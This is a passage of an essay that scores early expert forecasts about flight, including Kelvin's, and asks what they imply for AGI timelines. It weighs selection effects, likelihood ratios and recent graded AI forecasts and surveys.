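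Wilbur Wright was also discouraged for a time. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, he recalled telling Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers' second glider had just disappointed them, and Newcomb's article came out at about the same time. Wilbur was recounting his own mistake seven years later, so he may have made the story neater than it was. Few people knew the problem better than he did in 1901, yet he was flying a little over two years later.

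Other experts were hopeful well before then. The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose standing in the theory of heat was comparable to Kelvin's, lectured on flight in Vienna in 1894. He favoured winged machines over steerable balloons and admired Lilienthal's work. Langley's ten-year forecast of the same year was only about a year out, if the Wrights' long flights of 1905 count as practical, though his predictions for his own machine were much less accurate. Informed opinion was therefore divided, even among eminent physicists.

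Chanute judged the prospects of flight far better than Newcomb, yet he underestimated what flying machines would be able to do. Even after he knew the Wrights had succeeded, he wrote that flying machines were "not to be thought of as commercial carriers". He relied on Newcomb's argument from size and expected machines to stay small and carry few passengers. He noticed that faster machines need less wing, but he didn't think this would help enough. He also expected the weight of fuel to rule out long journeys. He correctly guessed, though, that the first use would probably be military.

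### Scoring Kelvin's forecasts

Four of Kelvin's recorded forecasts are definite enough to check, though three of them survive only in the press reports of 1902.

| Forecast | What settled it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1896: no good results from the trials people were hearing about | Clément Ader's machine failed in France in 1897, and Langley's last launch failed on 8 December 1903 | Mostly right |
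| 1902: dirigible balloons will never carry passengers from place to place | The Zeppelin airship *Bodensee* began a regular service between Friedrichshafen and Berlin on 24 August 1919 | Wrong |
| 1902: nobody can guide an airship across the Atlantic | The British airship R34 flew from Scotland to Long Island, arriving on 6 July 1919 | Wrong |
| 1902: no aeroplane will ever be practically successful | The US Army accepted a Wright aeroplane on 2 August 1909, and a daily London–Paris passenger service opened on 25 August 1919 | Wrong |

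Kelvin's 1896 forecast was mostly right, except that Chanute's gliders of that year influenced the Wrights' design, though Kelvin may not have heard of them. For the last forecast, 1919 is the safer date because the reporter had been asking about commercial travel. John Alcock and Arthur Brown also crossed the Atlantic by aeroplane before R34 did, flying non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland on 14 and 15 June 1919.

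Kelvin was only partly wrong when he said that airships could never have commercial value. A German company was selling tickets for airship trips by 1910, but the passenger business ended after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, while aeroplanes took over long-distance travel.

Kelvin's 1896 remark about having no faith in aerial navigation is too vague to score, since it expresses doubt without naming an event or a date. His remark that the day when people would soar around like birds was "a long way off" is also too vague. The Wrights were flying in circles three and a half years after he said it, which most people would not call a long way off. But Kelvin may have meant a time when ordinary people would fly, and that took decades.

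## Does the story show that experts who doubt advanced AI are wrong?

People who argue about AI timelines are forecasting when AI will reach a stated level, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In these arguments, the flight sceptics represent any eminent scientist who doubts a new technology, and people draw three conclusions from them. The mildest is that expert doubt does not prove a thing impossible, and one true case of experts wrongly doubting a technology is enough to establish that. A stronger conclusion is that expert doubt is weak evidence about timing, which takes a record of many forecasts to support. The boldest is that expert doubt is a sign that success is near, which does not follow from the story.

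### From rockets to AI

Enthusiasts for space travel were using the flight sceptics this way by the 1930s. In his book on rockets, P. E. Cleator, who founded the British Interplanetary Society, reminded readers that heavier-than-air flight had once seemed impossible. The astronomer Richard Woolley reviewed the book for Nature in March 1936, calling the analogy misleading and dismissing space travel as "essentially impracticable". Twenty years later, as Britain's new Astronomer Royal, he called it "utter bilge", the year before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

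The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke tells this story in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*, in a chapter that a blog reprinted as *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017). He calls the mistake a "failure of nerve", in which a person has all the relevant facts but cannot accept what they imply. His flight examples are Newcomb and another American astronomer, William Pickering, rather than Kelvin. After the first aeroplanes had flown, Pickering wrote that giant passenger machines crossing the Atlantic were a "wholly visionary" idea. Clarke also claims, wrongly, that scientists of the early 1900s almost unanimously declared flight impossible; Boltzmann and Langley are counterexamples.

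In the next chapter, which the same blog reprinted as *Arthur C. Clarke: use your imagination to see the future* (2017), Clarke discusses cases where the vital fact is still undiscovered. Ernest Rutherford, who had worked out the structure of the atom, made fun of people who expected atomic power. He died in 1937, before anyone knew that uranium nuclei could split and release energy. Clarke drew from this case what people now call Clarke's first law, which says that a "distinguished but elderly scientist" is "almost certainly right" when he says that something is possible and "very probably wrong" when he says that it is impossible.

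Clarke's law is partly a joke (he adds that in physics "elderly" means over thirty). But Kelvin's statement of the second law of thermodynamics also calls something impossible, and although he was only 26 when he wrote it, elderly physicists have repeated it for 175 years and nobody has built an engine that violates it. Clarke did not count correct claims of impossibility like this one, so he had no basis for saying that an elderly scientist who calls something impossible is "very probably" wrong.

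Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, used aviation in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) to argue against waiting for a clear warning before starting work on AI safety. His flight example is Wilbur Wright, who thought in 1901 that flight was fifty years off. He also cites the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but produced one three years later.

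Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, also uses the example of Wilbur Wright in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. Ord says the list of scientists who dismissed heavier-than-air flight is so long that it has become a cliché, and he offers Wilbur as the less familiar case. He also cautions that scientists have announced plenty of technologies that arrived decades late or never, a point that others who tell the story often leave out.

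Kelvin appears more often in lists of bad predictions, and popular writers sometimes pair him with Clarke's law. Yudkowsky and Ord chose a better example, because Wilbur Wright's remark has a known source, unlike the 1895 sentence attributed to Kelvin.

By 2026 much of the argument had moved from famous old mistakes to recent ones. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the programmer Dan Luu offers a narrow version of the old warning, that people who say something can never happen are probably wrong if it is already happening. He then checks the record of Zitron, a widely cited critic of the AI industry, who called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue rose 22 per cent the next year. In a 2022 review, Luu had found that the predictions of well-known futurists were generally wrong too.

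### Possibility, birds and brains

Fermi's case alone refutes the rule that whatever leading experts doubt will never happen. He knew as much as anyone about the physics, gave a nuclear chain reaction a low numerical probability, and then produced one himself. Kelvin's case is less useful because he doesn't call flight impossible in any of his dated remarks.

Some sceptics reply that flight was a special case because birds, which are heavier than air, had already shown that physics allows it. The usual answer is that brains, which are physical objects, show that physics also allows general intelligence. Anyone who thinks that no machine could have it must therefore explain why it requires living tissue.

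That answer correctly separates AGI from perpetual motion, which has no example in nature. But people had always watched birds, and that didn't help them predict when a machine would fly. Birds also didn't show how large a flying machine could be. The heaviest birds that fly weigh about 40 pounds, so Newcomb could still argue that a machine could not carry a man. Someone can likewise accept that brains prove intelligence is possible and still expect AGI to take a century.

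### What "fifty years away" tells a listener

Yudkowsky accepts that forecasts of a distant breakthrough can be right, since people also said flight was decades away when it was. But he argues that a person who calls a technology fifty years off often means only that he can't see how to build it, and he may feel the same two years before somebody succeeds. Most experts also work outside the leading project and lack its crucial knowledge. And they tend to judge the difficulty by this year's tools, although their successors will have better ones.

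A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If experts are just as likely to say "fifty years" when success is two years off as when it is fifty years off, the ratio is 1 and the remark carries no information about the date. Wilbur's mistake shows that a well-informed person can say it two years before success. It doesn't show how often people say it when success is distant, and nobody can calculate the ratio without that number.

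Yudkowsky has one piece of broader evidence, a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 352 researchers who had presented at leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. One group estimated when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast reached a 50 per cent chance after 121 years. Another group answered almost the same question about tasks instead of occupations, and their forecast reached 50 per cent after 44 years. A reader of the essay pointed out that the first group had already answered a series of questions about particular jobs, which may have pushed their final answer later. Even so, forecasts that differ by 77 years depending on how the question is asked are a poor guide to when machines will reach this level.

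Yudkowsky thinks people can rarely predict the timing of such developments more than a year or two ahead. If he is right, an optimist's firm forecast of AGI in five years is as doubtful as one of AGI in fifty years.

### Why doubt is not a good omen

Experts can make famous mistakes and still be worth listening to. Suppose inventors propose 100 technologies, of which 10 succeed. Experts dismiss 3 of the successes and 81 of the 90 failures.

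| | Experts dismissed it | Experts did not dismiss it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Failed | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Of the 84 proposals the experts dismissed, 3 succeeded (3.6 per cent), compared with 7 of the 16 they did not dismiss (44 per cent). The experts dismissed 30 per cent of the successes and 90 per cent of the failures, so a dismissal has a likelihood ratio of 30/90, or 1/3. It lowers the odds of success from 1:9 to 1:27, which is equivalent to the 3.6 per cent success rate.

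Suppose somebody then publishes a book of expert blunders. It includes only the 3 machines that experts dismissed but that worked, and leaves out the 81 that didn't work because few people would buy a book about them. A reader who knows nothing else sees three expert dismissals, all of them wrong. This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by choosing cases because of how they turned out.

The book would contain the same three stories however many of the failures the experts had dismissed. If they had dismissed 27 instead of 81, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and a dismissal would be no evidence either way. If they had dismissed only 9, the ratio would be 3, and a dismissal would be a good sign, since 3 of the 12 dismissed proposals would succeed, compared with 7 of the other 88. A reader therefore can't tell from the book how good the experts' judgment was.

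With real technologies, mistaken dismissals are also easier to notice than correct ones. The Wright brothers' flight on 17 December 1903 proved wrong those who had said powered aeroplanes were impossible, but there is usually no single event that proves a sceptic right, because another inventor can always try next year.

Expert doubt is a sign of approaching success only if experts doubt more often when success is near than when it is not, and the flight story gives no reason to assume that they do. People were laughing at the Aeronautical Society from 1866, 37 years before the Wright brothers flew, and for most of that time the laughter did not mean that success was close.

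### The optimists' blunders

AI has its own list of failed forecasts, made by optimists. In a MetaFilter discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, headed *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), one reader objected that AI had the opposite problem, because it had supposedly been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive.

An anonymous website, The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), collects examples. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The archive also quotes Marvin Minsky, another founder, as predicting in 1970 that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky maintained that the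 magazine that published the prediction had misquoted him, so the quotation may be as doubtful as the 1895 sentence attributed to Kelvin.

Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed this history in 2016. He placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and about 1973 and found that later writers had often exaggerated it. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because the early failures had embarrassed the field. The optimists' mistakes may therefore have helped make later experts cautious, but that doesn't mean the caution was correct.

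An archive that includes only failed optimistic forecasts has the same defect as a book of failed sceptical ones. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is somewhat better, because it also records successes. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the one that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses included a forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But five predictions is a very small sample, and the site picks the "loudest" ones, which are likely to be bolder than most.

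In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks draws a different lesson from aviation. He imagines that a time machine takes researchers who are trying to build flying machines in the 1890s to the cabin of a Boeing 747 for a few hours. They return knowing that flight is possible on a grand scale and start work on reclining seats and double-paned windows. Brooks was criticizing the AI of his day, which he thought copied the visible features of intelligence and missed what produces them. Critics of present methods similarly argue that if something basic is missing, improving what already exists won't produce human-level AI.

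The history of flight gives Brooks some support. Langley enlarged a model that had flown, and the full-size version fell into the Potomac twice. But Brooks's parable works only because the reader already knows that seats don't lift an aircraft. In 1900 it was much less obvious which work mattered. Gliding could have looked like a dangerous sport, but it was how the Wrights learned control. The history of flight can't show whether today's AI researchers are working on the equivalent of the seats or the wings, so the evidence has to come from AI.

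### The record of AI forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity and related technologies, including subject experts and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events. In a later review of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute scored the first 38 questions to be resolved. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had assigned an average probability of 24.6 per cent to the outcomes that occurred, while the superforecasters had assigned 9.7 per cent.

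Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology and expected too much. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters were too doubtful about one technology and too hopeful about another in the same exercise, so a general rule that doubters are right, or that they are wrong, would have failed for one of the two.

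Later results for AI mostly point the same way. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been about right.

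Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people by the newsletter AI Digest. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were close on some tests, too low on others and too high on one.

The table combines these sources. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real software faults. The "80 per cent time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that AI completes four times in five.

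| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Reached in July 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 80 per cent time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 | Todd |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
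| FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | Todd himself: 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents: 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents: 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, seven famous problems with million-dollar prizes. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd, though confirming the result could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of a Millennium solution by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. The median expert in Karger, Murphy and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025)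 came closer than the researchers, giving a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

Some forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. They found that measurable progress was running at roughly 65 per cent of the pace they had described, and raised that estimate to about 75 per cent in July. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output.

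A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main learned society, comes closer to what many sceptics claim. In it, 76 per cent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI (AAAI, 2025). The survey had 475 participants, two-thirds of them academics, according to The Decoder. The press stated the result more strongly, as in Gizmodo's headline *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*.

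Events since then have weakened the case for a near limit. In March 2025, Todd identified four sources of progress: larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning (training by reward), more computation while a model works on an answer, and software that lets models act as agents. All four have continued to produce gains. But nothing has yet proved the AAAI respondents wrong. Their prediction is harder to check than a forecast of a test score, because the question had no deadline, experts disagree about what would count as AGI, and a new technique added next year could be counted as either scaling or a departure from it.

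The scored forecasts are better evidence than the Kelvin anecdote because the forecasters gave a number and a date before anyone knew the answer, and their successes count along with their failures. We can therefore measure how far off they were and in which direction. Someone whose AI forecasts have repeatedly been too slow has reason to move the next one earlier, but an expert's doubt alone is not evidence that the expert is wrong.

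Even this record is weaker evidence than the number of entries suggests, because one burst of progress can raise many test scores at once. Ten misses may amount to one or two independent surprises. Todd's review also covers only 18 months, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. Accurate forecasts of test scores are also weak evidence of being right about AGI. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected machines to outperform people only after 2030 were at least as accurate about the 2025 scores as those who expected it sooner. Two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if one of them thinks the tests leave out most of what matters.
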